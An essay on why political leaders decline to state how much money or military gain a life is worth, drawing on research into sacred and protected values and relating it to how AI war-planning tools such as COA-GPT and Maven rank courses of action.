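# Taboo trade-offs in war planning: why leaders will not price lives, and what an AI planner can do without the price

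## The missing number in a war plan

Planning a war means choosing between operations that differ in cost, duration, military gain and likely deaths. Military staffs routinely estimate these quantities, but political leaders seldom tell them how much money or military advantage one life is worth. The omission is often deliberate. Psychologists have studied why people refuse such comparisons, and military analysts have spent decades trying to make them anyway. AI systems now draft and rank plans too, and they may need the comparison stated explicitly where a human staff could manage without it.

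Suppose a government has decided to capture a port, and its staff offers two plans. In the fast plan, troops attack within two weeks. It costs $2 billion, with about 300 expected deaths, counting soldiers and civilians on all sides. In the slow plan, troops surround the port first, and the operation takes two months. It costs $5 billion, with about 200 expected deaths. These figures are invented, and we assume that both plans succeed and that the delay matters only through its cost. The leader has read both summaries and said only that every life matters.

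The staff can't pick a plan from that. They can infer that fewer deaths are better if all else is equal, but the slow plan costs $3 billion more and spares about 100 people, which comes to about $30 million per life. A leader should prefer the slow plan if they would pay more than that to spare a life, and the fast plan if they would pay less. Staff who don't know which is true of their leader have no grounds for ranking either plan first.

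If the staff takes the leader literally and no sum is too large to spare a life, the slow plan wins. But then any plan that spares one more person for another $10 billion would beat it, and calling off the attack might beat them all. Few governments that order an attack can mean that. The leader could instead cap expected deaths at 250, which would rule out the fast plan without mentioning dollars. Somebody still has to choose 250 over 350, though, and at 350 both plans pass, so the staff again has no way to choose between them.

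### Weights, rates and the plans nobody needs them for

The leader in this example is the principal, the person or body a planner works for. A cabinet or a senior commander could also be the principal. An AI planner is an AI system that generates, compares or recommends courses of action for a principal. A program that drew up the two port plans and recommended one would be an AI planner.

To recommend one, a planner needs a rule for turning several quantities into an order of preference. The standard device is an objective function, a formula that gives each plan a single score. For the port it might be:

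total loss = cost in dollars + *w* × expected deaths

The planner then recommends the plan with the smallest total. The weight *w* sets how much each expected death adds to that total. With *w* at $10 million, the fast plan comes to $5 billion and the slow plan to $7 billion, so the planner recommends the fast plan. If *w* is $50 million and the port, the enemy and the troops stay the same, the totals are $17 billion and $15 billion, and the planner recommends the slow plan.

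An exchange rate is how much of one thing the principal would give up for one unit of another. The other term in the formula is in dollars, so *w* is the exchange rate between money and lives. Where a planner scores everything in points, the rate is the ratio of two weights. If a death subtracts six points and a day's delay subtracts two, one death counts as much as three days' delay. The port formula also contains a less obvious rate, because it counts a civilian's death the same as a soldier's and an enemy's the same as a compatriot's, which many principals would object to.

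The staff can reject some plans without choosing a weight. Suppose they add a third plan, with a cost of $6 billion and 250 expected deaths. The slow plan is cheaper and has fewer expected deaths, so they can reject the third plan whatever *w* is. The remaining plans make up the efficient frontier, the set of plans for which no alternative is better on one count without being worse on the other. Here those are the fast plan and the slow plan, and choosing between them requires a judgment about *w*.

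Officers routinely work with weights like this. The Army Chemical Review describes a US Army method for comparing courses of action in which the staff develops the criteria, the commander approves them, and each criterion gets a weight for its relative importance. In Marine Corps University's planning lesson *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, a commander names his own criteria but attaches no numbers to them. The potential for friendly casualties comes last in his list, which also includes tempo, logistics and political considerations.

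Someone further down the chain of command may have to supply the numbers. In *Risk-Decision Methodology* (2025), Lance Brender, a retired Army major, proposes that planners compare courses of action by how far each reduces a few weighted risks. Risks to the mission always carry more weight than risks to the force, meaning the loss of friendly troops and equipment, but how much more, whether double or triple, is "completely at the planner's discretion". This is one officer's proposal on an Army website, not Army doctrine. Still, under his method a staff officer would set the rate at which soldiers' lives are traded for military success, and the commander might never notice that anyone had set it.

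An experiment with a language model shows the same thing in code. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) had a version of GPT-4 plan an attack across a river, then played out the plans in a modified copy of the video game *StarCraft II*. Their scoring system gave a plan 10 points for each enemy unit neutralised and 10 for each friendly unit that advanced over a bridge, and took away 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and each retreat over a bridge. Losing a friendly unit therefore counted as much as neutralising an enemy unit or crossing a bridge. Tank and scout units counted the same, and the score left out civilians and money. Other things equal, a plan that lost eight units to destroy nine would beat a plan with no losses on either side.

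The two researchers needed that score to measure results in a game, and nobody has suggested using it to run a real war. They also recorded each side's casualties separately. But to get a single total they had to choose some rate, because even leaving friendly losses out would have given those losses a weight of zero.

### Which trades give offence

A planner can ask how much weight to give fuel and, at worst, get no answer. Asking the same about lives can end a career because of what people are being asked to trade. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) starts from the idea of a sacred value, which a moral community treats as so infinitely important that weighing it against ordinary goods is forbidden.

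A routine trade-off sets one ordinary good against another. Their example is buying food or a house, and a military one would be paying more for fuel to fly fewer but larger aircraft. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another. In their example, a hospital director has one liver for two dying boys. In war, it might set the life of a pilot, who is safer at high altitude, against the lives of civilians below, who are safer if the pilot flies low and sees the target clearly.

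A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one. Here the same director can either pay for one boy's transplant or spend the $1,000,000 on equipment and salaries, the kind of choice that provoked moral outrage in the experiments. The port decision, as the staff has written it up, is a clear taboo trade-off, with about 100 lives on one side and $3 billion on the other. Military gain is harder to classify. A week's head start looks like an ordinary good, but a leader who believes the nation's survival depends on that week will see a sacred value on both sides.

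### Three reasons for saying nothing

The leader's remark that every life matters could reflect quite different states of mind, and the staff could not tell which from the words alone.

The leader may have a rate and be using the public statement to hide it. Perhaps the finance minister has heard in private that $3 billion is acceptable for 100 lives but not for ten. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that what a community declares about a sacred value is an expressed preference, and that its members' choices may contradict it.

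Or the leader may have no rate at all for trading lives against dollars. Such a person might sincerely value a life at $10 million on Monday and $80 million on Thursday. As Tetlock and colleagues note, decision researchers have long found that people struggle to compare things across unlike dimensions and fall back on shortcuts. One is elimination by aspects, in which people strike out every option that fails on one attribute, then move on to the next. A leader who rejects any operation longer than six weeks has chosen the fast plan without weighing deaths against dollars.

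The remaining possibility is that the leader refuses on principle to form a rate. Tetlock and colleagues argue that difficulty can't fully explain such refusals, since apples and oranges are also hard to compare, yet shoppers compare them every week without shame. They describe the deeper kind of refusal with a term from moral philosophy, constitutive incommensurability, which applies when comparing two values undermines one of them. Parents who name a price for their child, however high, have failed as parents. A head of government might feel the same about soldiers, and believe that anyone willing to price their lives is unfit to send them to war.

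The participants in these two experiments were campus activists and readers of a hospital story, so the results are little help in estimating how common each attitude is among heads of government. A cabinet could easily contain all of them. The difference matters a good deal to a planner. A leader who is hiding a rate might tell a trusted aide. A leader who has no rate might work one out under patient questioning, or might invent a figure to end the meeting. A leader who refuses on principle would find the question offensive, and an adviser who filled in a number anyway would be doing what the leader had ruled out.

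### What the machines do in late 2026

Several armed forces have decision-support systems, software that gathers military data, draws conclusions from it and presents them to the people who decide. None has announced that it lets an AI system choose its wars or campaigns. The best documented decision-support system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, an American system that mainly helps with targeting. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an Army corps using it in 2022 needed only 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. By early 2026 all US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations by region or function, had licences for it. In March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) described a memo intended to give the system stable long-term funding. *Beyond Targeting*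 also cites Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments with both tactical and strategic systems.

Tools that write and compare whole plans are at an earlier stage but are developing quickly. Thunderforge, a US project launched in 2025, aims to draft operations plans, wargame courses of action and compare their risks (DefenseScoop, 2025). US Space Command tried three AI tools on its campaign order for 2026, in a process one of its staff called "AI generated, human curated" (Oxford, 2026, *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning*). The head of US Transportation Command told DefenseScoop that AI lets his staff produce options sooner for other commanders to consider (*Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI*, 2026). During the war with Iran, technical experts working beside that command's operators prototyped dozens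 of apps (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). COA-GPT has grown from the game experiment into a testbed that soldiers tried at a large Army exercise in July 2026, though the Army still calls it experimental.

The largest recent step is Agent Network, which the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) launched in June 2026. Its software agents scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". In *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials promise that the network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. They also promise to reduce "collateral risk", but do not say how much speed or military effect they would give up to do so.

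Some doubt how well people can supervise these systems. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme admitted to a reporter that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge, and Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) adds that governing them all will be nearly impossible. At a September hearing in Washington, critics warned that AI targeting may move too fast for the humans who are supposed to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

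The missing weight affects how an AI planner ranks its options. Collins (2026) reports in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* that in US Air Force experiments in 2025, two vendors' systems produced over 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems in an hour, about 300 per problem, and ranked them by the situation and the commander's intent. No commander will read 300 options, so the ranking largely determines which one is chosen. But the commander's intent may leave out the weight that the ranking depends on. Goecks and Waytowich told their model to cross the river, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective, but their mission order didn't specify how many friendly units it could lose.

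The test results so far don't tell us much about this either. In a trial at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system built courses of action in under a minute, and evaluators rated 97 percent of them viable, compared with 48 percent for human planners, who took about 19 minutes. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* adds that the vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand and that the trial lasted two weeks. But "viable" here meant that a plan could work with the fuel and forces available, which is true of both port plans. The essay and the official statements both leave decisions about risk and cost to the commander, but a commander who accepts the top plan on a ranked list also accepts the weights used to rank it, whoever chose them.

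An AI planner working on the port would have estimates of each plan's cost and deaths, and an instruction to recommend one. It would lack the number that decides between the plans, which is the weight to give deaths against cost, because its principal prefers not to state it. What may the planner do when the omission is deliberate?

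## Why putting a price on a life provokes outrage

The port staff could end their uncertainty by asking the leader how many dollars to spend per life spared. Many people would find that question offensive, and its difficulty alone doesn't explain why. Fiske and Tetlock (1997) argue in *Taboo Trade-offs* that the person asking has applied the rules of buying and selling to people who belong to each other in some other way, and that listeners take this as an attack on the relationship.

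### Four ways of dealing with each other

Alan Fiske had already proposed that people in every culture organise their dealings by four basic models. Under communal sharing, everyone in the group counts as the same and nobody tracks what each person gives or takes. Examples are a family dinner and national defence, which covers every resident without charging them individually. Under authority ranking, people are ordered by rank, so a general's command overrides a captain's. Under equality matching, people keep their exchanges even, as when friends take turns hosting each other. Fiske and Tetlock's military example is the United States bombing a Libyan barracks in return for the bombing of a Marine barracks. Under market pricing, people use ratios such as prices, wages and rents.

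The models differ in how much arithmetic they allow. Communal sharing only separates members from outsiders. Authority ranking places a general above a colonel but doesn't specify by how much. Equality matching lets people add and subtract, as long as they are counting the same kind of thing. Ratios make sense only under market pricing, and weighing combinations of unlike things requires ratios.

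In their example, four people in a car pool take turns driving. A fifth person asks to join, and proposes to drive every eighth day instead of every fifth because she has a Mercedes. The others could work out whether riding in her car is worth the extra driving, since people make similar calculations when they buy a car. Her proposal would still annoy them, because they expect everyone to take equal turns and she wants to drive less in exchange for providing a nicer car.

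The port formula, which added the cost in dollars to *w* times the expected deaths, requires market pricing, because *w* is a ratio of dollars to deaths. A leader who thinks of the nation's soldiers as family has no such ratio. Under strict communal sharing, the staff couldn't even add up the deaths. Fiske and Tetlock point out that someone whose friends have split into a group of five and a group of three has no formula for choosing between the groups. Leaders do count casualties, so presumably few of them apply the model that strictly.

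One thing can also fall under several models at once. At a diplomatic reception, an ambassador helps herself to food that the host's staff bought at a market, sits where her seniority puts her, and will owe the host an invitation in return. This causes no trouble unless she mixes the models openly, for example by saying she owes nothing because she ate only crackers. A soldier's life mixes them in much the same way. The army pays him a wage, he obeys his officers, he takes his turn on guard, and he expects his comrades to come back for him however great the risk. People accept a finance ministry budgeting for his wages and pension, but they object if it enters his death in the same accounts.

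Cultures differ in where they apply each model. In nineteenth-century West Africa, people could respectably discuss how many brass rods to exchange for a slave or a wife, but would have found it ridiculous to name a price for a millet field. The French colonisers of what is now Burkina Faso put prices on so many things that the Moose people there told a story in which French parents hand their grown children an itemised bill for raising them. Pricing the risks of war was once normal too. During the Civil War, a wealthy American could pay another man to serve in his place, but Tetlock and colleagues note that this was no longer acceptable by the First World War.

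Fiske and Tetlock expect the offence to grow with the distance between the model people think should apply and the one somebody uses. They rank the models in the order above, with communal sharing at the top. A soldier who stops obeying because his pay is too low has dropped two steps, from authority ranking to market pricing. A three-step drop, from communal sharing to market pricing, should offend most. One of their examples is offering someone $200,000, payable to a beneficiary, to kill themselves. The direction of the exchange also matters. People may buy a birthday present but not sell one they receive. That could explain why spending $3 billion to save 100 people sounds generous while letting 100 people die to save $3 billion sounds monstrous, though at the port the two sentences describe the same choice.

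The evidence for this ranking was thin in 1997. Fiske and Tetlock had pilot data and many examples, and they left open whether anyone could measure the distances. The account also risks being circular, because they say people can't tell from a model alone where to apply it. If we know that lives belong to communal sharing only because people get angry when someone prices them, we can't use communal sharing to explain the anger. The account is more persuasive when set against its main rival, the view that people just find lives and money hard to compare.

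### Hard to compare or wrong to compare

Fiske and Tetlock call the rival explanation cognitive incommensurability. People may balk at a comparison because they have never made one like it and their culture gives them no standard for making it. If so, practice or a patient analyst should help, and nobody needs to feel ashamed of trying to make the comparison.

Constitutive incommensurability is a different problem, because the comparison itself damages one of the values. Fiske and Tetlock quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that it is "impoverishing" to compare the value of a marriage with a rise in salary. Suppose a husband works out that he would leave his wife for an extra $400,000 a year. Even if nobody has offered him the money and his sum is correct, his wife would have good reason to think differently of the marriage if she found the calculation.

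Offering more money doesn't repair this kind of damage. In another of their examples, an entrepreneur offers $3 million for a beautiful old cemetery, which she wants to turn into a horror park with a brothel attached, and then raises her offer to $5 million. Most people would think the second offer just as bad as the first, whereas it would be some improvement if the only problem were that $3 million was too low.

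The explicit comparison provokes the outrage. Fiske and Tetlock accept that people trade love and safety against money all the time. People work evenings they could spend with a spouse, and parents don't spend everything they own on their children's health. People tolerate these choices as long as they follow from habit and nobody has to state them. By this account, the leader could read both summaries, choose the fast port plan and feel no guilt about the trade until an aide divided $3 billion by 100 to get a price per life.

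The two explanations predict different reactions to hesitation. If pricing a life is merely hard, observers should respect someone who takes a long time over it, but if it is wrong, they should judge that person more harshly for considering it so long.

### The student activists and the hospital director

Tetlock and colleagues ran two experiments on this question. Between 1991 and 1994 they recruited 127 students from campus political groups, ranging from the Libertarian Party to the Spartacist Youth League, and identified 90 who were consistent libertarians, conservatives, liberals or Marxists. The students judged five routine trades, such as buying a house, and nine taboo ones, including paying for votes, body parts or adoption rights, and paying someone to serve a jail sentence or perform military service. They used seven-point scales to report how angry each trade made them, whether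 the law should allow it, and what they thought of a person who would permit it. The researchers combined the answers into an outrage score, which averaged 4.48 for the taboo trades and 2.68 for the routine ones.

Only the libertarians showed hardly any annoyance at the taboo trades, though there were just 12 of them. Socialists objected more than any other group to the routine trades. Liberals objected more than conservatives did to paying doctors and lawyers.

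None of the nine taboo trades involved weighing money against deaths. The researchers also chose trades in things that Americans could not legally buy or sell, so some of the anger may have been disapproval of breaking the law. The first experiment alone is therefore only weak evidence about the port.

The students also read about a member of the student government who refused to oppose funding for a campus group, although the group had invited a speaker who favoured auctioning adoption rights. Students who were angrier about taboo trades tended to think worse of this representative too, with correlations of about 0.3, even though the representative hadn't proposed selling anything. A minister might likewise take some blame for keeping an adviser who puts prices on lives, even if the minister never uses the prices.

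The second experiment came closer to the port decision. Each of 228 participants read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, the hospital director. In half of them, Robert chose between a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny and $1 million for other hospital needs. In the rest he chose between Johnny and another sick boy. He either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and made it after long thought. Then he either saved Johnny or didn't. These were the average outrage scores, again out of seven:

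| Robert's choice | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Money or Johnny: kept the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Money or Johnny: saved Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| One boy or the other: saved the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| One boy or the other: saved Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |

Long deliberation raised participants' average outrage from 3.23 to 4.48 when the choice was between a child and money, but lowered it from 4.37 to 3.18 when the choice was between two children. Participants seem to have felt that the choice between two children was worth agonising over and the choice between a child and money was not.

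Participants judged Robert more harshly for taking a long time to decide, even when he saved Johnny. When he saved him quickly, his score was 1.51, the lowest in the experiment. When he did so after long thought, it was 3.43, about the same as when he thought for a long time and then let one of two boys die. Participants were also more willing to see him lose his job or face other punishment if he had deliberated (3.13) than if he had decided quickly (1.66). They held his difficulty in deciding against him even though he made the choice they wanted, which is hard to explain if money and lives are simply awkward to compare.

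On this evidence, a leader who spent three weeks comparing the port plans and then chose the slow one could look worse than a leader who chose it at once. Saying that every life matters therefore seems shrewd, since it is a quick answer that favors life. Asking the leader for *w* would take away that advantage, because the leader could not answer without considering the trade. If an AI planner asked for *w* and logged the exchange, there would be a written record that the leader had considered it.

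But in the story, Robert either decided quickly and found the decision easy, or decided slowly and found it difficult, so we can't tell from the results whether participants minded the time he took or the fact that he was torn. If people mind the time, any long government study of costs and casualties is dangerous. If they mind a leader who seems tempted by the money, a cabinet might commission a six-month study without much harm, provided that no minister ever appears to waver.

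### Moral cleansing

Besides anger at the offender, Tetlock and colleagues expected people to feel tainted by a forbidden thought and to make up for it by reaffirming the threatened value, which they call moral cleansing. They asked the student activists how willing they were to volunteer against a fictitious ballot measure that would legalise the buying and selling of adoption rights. Half the students answered before reading the list of taboo trades and half afterwards. Willingness among liberals was 4.35 before and 5.68 after, and among conservatives it was 4.48 and 5.46. Libertarians were near 2 and Marxists above 5 both before and after.

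In the hospital experiment, participants could make amends by helping a campaign for organ donation. Those who had read about a choice between money and Johnny were more willing to help than those who had read about a choice between two boys (4.88 against 4.06). They were most willing when Robert had hesitated over the money, even if he then saved Johnny. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that his hesitation left participants uneasy because it had been a close call and the next decision might go the other way.

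These participants had done nothing wrong and had only read a story. But the researchers themselves raise a plainer explanation than a feeling of contamination. A story about a shortage of livers might persuade people that organ donation needs help, and a list that includes paying for adoption rights might make a campaign against such trades seem more urgent. Their experiments couldn't separate the two explanations. The effects were also modest, explaining 7 or 8 percent of the variation in people's answers, and participants only had to promise to volunteer.

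If leaders react in the same way, a cabinet that has just argued over casualties and cost might follow the meeting with more money for veterans or a speech about sacrifice. This is a guess, but if it is right, staff trying to infer from a leader's behaviour how much the leader would pay per life could mistake a gesture of discomfort for a willingness to pay more.

### Which choices feel difficult

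The people who judged Robert were onlookers. Hanselmann and Tanner (2008), in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, put people in the decision-maker's position and asked how difficult the choice felt. In one of their taboo cases, the head of a flooded village must choose between better flood protection and a facelift for the village square. Their tragic cases set one serious value against another, such as safety at work against protecting the environment. Their routine case was a choice between job offers.

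In the first experiment, 84 Zurich students rated the taboo choices easiest, with an average difficulty of 2.34 out of seven, compared with 2.89 for the routine choice and 5.25 for the tragic ones. On a separate scale, they rated the taboo choices slightly more unpleasant than the routine one (3.28 against 2.90) and the tragic ones most unpleasant (4.75). In a second experiment, 130 students gave the same order of difficulty, with averages of 3.11 for taboo, 3.77 for routine and 4.64 for tragic choices, but the difference in unpleasantness between taboo and routine choices was not statistically significant.

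Hanselmann and Tanner suggest that a sacred value works as a shortcut. Once people see that one option protects something inviolable, they need no further reason to choose it. The students didn't find these choices hard, which is further evidence against the idea that people avoid pricing lives because the comparison is hard. The shortcut also fits the hospital story. People find it easy to put a sacred value above money, and they think well of others who find it easy.

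The shortcut may depend on the alternative being minor, though. Nearly everyone in the first experiment strongly favored flood protection, with an average of 1.26 on a scale where 1 meant "clearly in favor". Renovating a square matters little compared with preventing a flood, so the choice might have felt easy even to someone who held nothing sacred. The students rated the sacredness of flood protection only a little above the middle of the scale. Hanselmann and Tanner never raised the stakes on the money side to see when the choice stopped being easy. At the port, there is $3 billion on that side, and a finance minister could list the hospitals it would build. Such a list might well change minds. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade once someone presents it as a routine or tragic one.

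An easy decision can also be expensive. *The price of not putting a price on love* describes how people shop for things that symbolise love. Even experienced buyers chose more expensive items over equally appealing cheaper ones. People also searched less for low prices and were less willing to haggle. When the researchers removed either the money or the loved one from the decision, people were more likely to weigh costs and benefits. A leader who won't compare lives with money may similarly overpay, spending a fortune to spare a few people in one operation when the same sum would have spared many more in another.

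### From hospitals to cabinets

The participants in these studies were in a different position from a war cabinet. The activists were American students in the early 1990s, and the people who chose between flood protection and a village square were students in Zurich. All of them were responding to cases on paper, and Hanselmann and Tanner acknowledge that theirs stirred only mild emotions.

Direct replications of the 2000 experiments are hard to find. The closest study is *Sacred values do not always elicit moral outrage*, in which Wastell, Wagland and Ebrahimi measured reactions to a taboo trade involving a child's life in Australian and Chinese samples. Both groups reacted more moderately than Tetlock's Americans, so the strength of the outrage probably varies by country, and a leader in Canberra may have less to fear than one in Washington. The exact American figures deserve little weight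 in any case, since each version of the hospital story had fewer than 30 readers on average.

The story also differs from a war plan in ways that could matter more than the choice of participants. Johnny has a name and an age, while the port plans give only expected deaths, and nobody can say in advance who will die. Some of the dead will be enemy soldiers, whom many voters would not count as members of their community. By Fiske and Tetlock's account, pricing those deaths should cause less offence, but neither experiment tested this. Participants also learned how long Robert thought about his decision and how he felt about it. Voters seldom learn this about a cabinet, and Fiske and Tetlock list secrecy among the tactics leaders use to avoid blame.

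In other respects the reaction in politics could be stronger. Tetlock and colleagues expect people to express more outrage when others who share their beliefs are watching, though they hadn't tested this. Political arguments nearly always have an audience. A leader also has to worry about more than the average voter. The libertarian students would not have minded a price on lives, but a rival could still swing a close vote by angering enough other people.

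Some of the anger may have practical grounds. Fiske and Tetlock cite work by Lerner, Newman and Tetlock in which people objected somewhat less to the sale of organs and adoption rights when they learned that everyone involved was reasonably well off. Part of their objection had been a fear that poor people would sell out of desperation. People who object to a price on soldiers' lives may similarly worry about whose lives will be priced lowest. A government could ease that worry by using the same figure for every soldier, rich or poor, but this would not satisfy people who think there should be no figure.

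## How absolute protected values are

When a leader says that no sum of money could justify a soldier's death, the staff could take this to mean that *w* is infinite. Psychologists call such a commitment a protected value, meaning one that a person refuses to trade for anything else, especially money. A person can hold a protected value alone, unlike a sacred value, which belongs to a community. Researchers usually identify protected values by naming an action, such as cutting down an old-growth forest, and asking whether the person has no objection, would accept it if the benefits were great enough, or would reject it however great the benefits. Anyone who picks the last answer counts as having a protected value.

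### Rules about actions

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that these answers come from rules about what people may do, not from placing an enormous value on the thing being protected. Someone with a rule against taking part in cutting down forests usually makes the same choice as someone who values forests and wants as many as possible to survive, but the two would disagree if cutting down one forest would save ten others.

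Baron and Spranca derived several predictions from this idea, and in the five studies in *Protected Values*, each predicted property was associated with a refusal to trade. Lim and Baron then presented about 230 students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States with 20 actions, ranging from logging untouched forest to paying workers as little as possible. The students gave the absolute answer 54.5 percent of the time, and the three countries didn't differ significantly.

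One prediction is that people with protected values will care little about quantity, because a rule is broken whether someone breaks it once or many times. *What's bad is easy* gives the example of a person who thinks one abortion is as bad as 100. Lim and Baron asked students whether an action would be worse if twice as many people did it. Students who opposed an action but could imagine accepting it said yes 50 percent of the time, while those who rejected it absolutely said yes only 36 percent of the time, although they felt more strongly about it. A leader with a rule against shelling homes might see little difference between a plan that shells one street and one that shells five.

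Protected values should also make people care whether they take part themselves. In Baron and Spranca's test question, as Lim and Baron describe it, someone can buy the last share in a company that does the thing they object to. If they don't, another buyer will, and the share price will be the same either way. Refusing would change only who owns the share, but people with protected values tend to think they should refuse. In Lim and Baron's study, when students' opposition to something was absolute, 84 percent of the time they thought it wrong to invest in a company or government that did it. When their opposition wasn't absolute, the figure was 51 percent. A leader who thinks this way might refuse to bomb a bridge crowded with refugees even knowing that an ally will bomb it that night anyway.

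People can be expected to treat these rules as moral obligations that bind everyone, including those who disagree. When students rejected an action absolutely, they said 87 percent of the time that it would be wrong even in a country where everyone approved of it, compared with 62 percent when they opposed it less absolutely. They were also more likely to say that anyone who claims the action is necessary is just looking after their own interests (85 percent against 60). So if a general says some civilian deaths are unavoidable, a leader with a protected value might suspect the general of making excuses for the army.

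If the rules concern actions, people who hold them should object more to causing harm than to letting the same harm happen, a tendency known as omission bias. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found this link in three experiments. In a typical question, an epidemic will kill 1,000 children, and a vaccine would save them but kill 100 others. Participants say whether they would use the vaccine and the most deaths from it they would accept. Someone who cared only about the number of dead children would accept up to 999, but many people accept far fewer, and those with protected values tend to accept fewer still.

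The link is weak. Baron and Leshner (2000) repeated the test with eight such dilemmas in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* and found an average correlation of only −0.18. Ritov and Baron themselves found only a weak tendency for people with protected values to ignore the number of harmful acts. They also found that some people would sacrifice a value to prevent a loss but not to make a gain. If leaders do the same, one who won't risk lives to capture a port might risk them to stop the enemy from capturing it.

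### Asking for exceptions

Baron and Leshner suspected that many people give the absolute answer because they haven't thought very hard. Someone who says that no benefit could justify destroying a rainforest may not have considered a cure for malaria. In their first experiment, they interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, and the students rejected 57 percent of them absolutely. For each action a student had rejected this way, the interviewer asked for a benefit that would make it acceptable. Students could think of one about half the time, but they changed only about 10 percent of their absolute answers.

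Perhaps the students had wanted to give a qualified answer but the questionnaire hadn't offered one. Baron and Leshner gave another 50 people more answers to choose from and some new actions to judge, including dropping an atom bomb. In 28 percent of cases, participants said the action was unacceptable as a general rule but there should be exceptions. In 38 percent, they still said they could imagine no situation in which it was acceptable.

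A later experiment had a better control, because some of its 63 participants looked for exceptions to only half of their values. For those values, absolute answers fell from 48 to 34 percent, while for the other half they stayed almost the same (46 and 47 percent). So the drop came from thinking about exceptions, and it didn't extend to values the participants hadn't examined. An adviser who got a leader to admit an exception to a rule against bombing museums could not assume that the leader's rule against bombing homes had become less absolute too.

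Most of the exceptions would be of little use to the port staff. Participants came up with 33 exceptions to values they had called absolute. In 20 of these they traded the value for more of the same value, such as some lives for more lives, and in only nine did they trade it for something different. A leader who accepts some deaths to prevent more has accepted a tragic trade-off, but the staff still don't know how many dollars to spend per life. In 16 of the 33 cases, participants kept their absolute answer even after writing down an exception to it.

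Baron and Leshner also asked 52 people to imagine being president and having to cut government programmes, such as famine relief or the enforcement of civil rights laws. When both programmes on offer served protected values, in 66 percent of cases participants saw nothing immoral in sacrificing one of them. But in 23 percent of cases they said that such choices can always be avoided, about twice as often as when no protected value was involved.

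People may have given way less than these results suggest. The interviewer had suggested to the students that some of their values might not really be protected, and some may have taken this as a hint to back down. In an online version, the overall share of absolute answers fell only from 57 to 54 percent, because participants became stricter about some actions that nobody had asked them to reconsider.

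### Small risks and small harms

Someone who gives a death infinite weight must refuse a one-in-ten-million chance of it as firmly as a certain death. Expected harm is the probability of the harm multiplied by its weight, and any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity.

Baron and Leshner had 49 people play a regulator deciding whether to approve genetically engineered wheat. The possible benefits included halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, and the possible harms included rare fatal allergies and the extinction of wild species. The researchers counted participants as having a protected value if they said the wheat was acceptable only with no chance of harm, or not even then. When the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, participants approved the wheat in 43 percent of the cases where they had expressed such a value. Approval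 fell to 10 percent when the chance of harm was one in 1,000, and to 8 percent when it was one in ten. In cases without a protected value, approval fell from 86 to 34 percent over the same range.

People may have rounded one in ten million down to zero. A further experiment with 52 people therefore also varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125. The harms included refusing life-saving surgery to someone who can't pay. People with protected values were less willing to accept harm overall, but the amount affected their answers about as much as it affected everyone else's. They accepted a one-in-ten-million chance of a single occurrence more than half the time. So people who say quantity is irrelevant may still let it influence what they permit.

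On this evidence, many people who give absolute answers place only finite weight on the value they are protecting. But in more than half of the wheat cases with a protected value, participants refused even the smallest risk in return for a certain benefit, and some of them may have meant their absolute answers literally.

War involves many small risks. Baron and Leshner point out that applying a policy repeatedly turns a probability into a frequency. If each of 500 air strikes has a 1 percent chance of killing a civilian, about five will probably do so. A leader who approves them all because each seems safe enough has accepted those deaths, perhaps without noticing.

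Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". They suggest asking people about small harms and extrapolating to large ones, but leave open whether people would accept this. A leader who would not spend $50 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death might strongly object to being told that this values a life at less than $50 million.

### The same people, asked differently

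Even the finding that people with protected values ignore quantity depends on how researchers ask the question. Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, gave 74 students three dilemmas. In one, opening a dam would save 20 species of fish but wipe out others downstream. Half the students named the largest loss they would accept. The other half said whether they would open the dam if it wiped out two species, then six, and so on up to 18.

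The two methods gave opposite results. Among students who had to name a limit, those with more protected values accepted smaller losses (a correlation of −0.57). Among students who went through the list, those with more protected values accepted larger losses to save the 20 species (0.38). Bartels and Medin think an open question draws attention to whether to do any harm at all, while a list presupposes that some trade is acceptable and draws attention to the net benefit. They compare this to owning an heirloom. The owner may be unwilling to sell it at any price, but after deciding to sell, may insist on the best price out of respect for it.

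Each method had only about 37 students, and Bartels and Medin report Baron's objection that a student who says yes all the way up the list may simply prefer acting to doing nothing, without paying attention to the numbers. Still, the port staff should be careful how they ask about casualties. A leader asked for a maximum might say 150, then choose a plan with 200 expected deaths when shown several plans side by side. Similarly, Bartels (2008) found that people's moral rules affected whether they approved of a harmful choice when they judged it alone, but the total harm mattered more when they judged two together.

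People's judgments also depend on the cases they have just considered. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues describe an experiment in *Attending to Moral Values* in which people who had first read gruesome dilemmas were more willing to do harm for a greater good in ordinary ones. People who had first read dilemmas in which the harm did enormous good were less willing. A leader might judge the port plans differently after a briefing on a massacre than after one on a nearly bloodless victory.

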